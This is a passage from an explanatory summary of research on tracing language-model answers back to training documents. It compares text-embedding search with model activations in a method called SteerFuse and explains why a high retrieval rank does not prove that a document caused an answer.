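Activations contributed less than these figures suggest. About 96% of what SteerFuse gained by combining its two parts came from the text search. On plain questions, text embeddings were also the best input for ScoringModel, whose success rate was between 76.5% and 78.2% for all nine models. The models differ greatly in size, so with results this similar, the method probably didn't rely mainly on their internals. Activations helped most when the researchers had replaced the words of the question. ScoringModel then did more than three times as well with activations alone as with text embeddings alone.

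That advantage might not come from training on the invented articles, and the researchers did not check by comparing models trained with and without them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that can retrieve training text similar to its output, but that text did not necessarily produce the output. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer. Their models were trained on reworded versions of each article as well as the original, so a model might well give the same answer if it had not been trained on the original. To show that the article was responsible, an auditor would have to remove it and every reworded version, then retrain the model.
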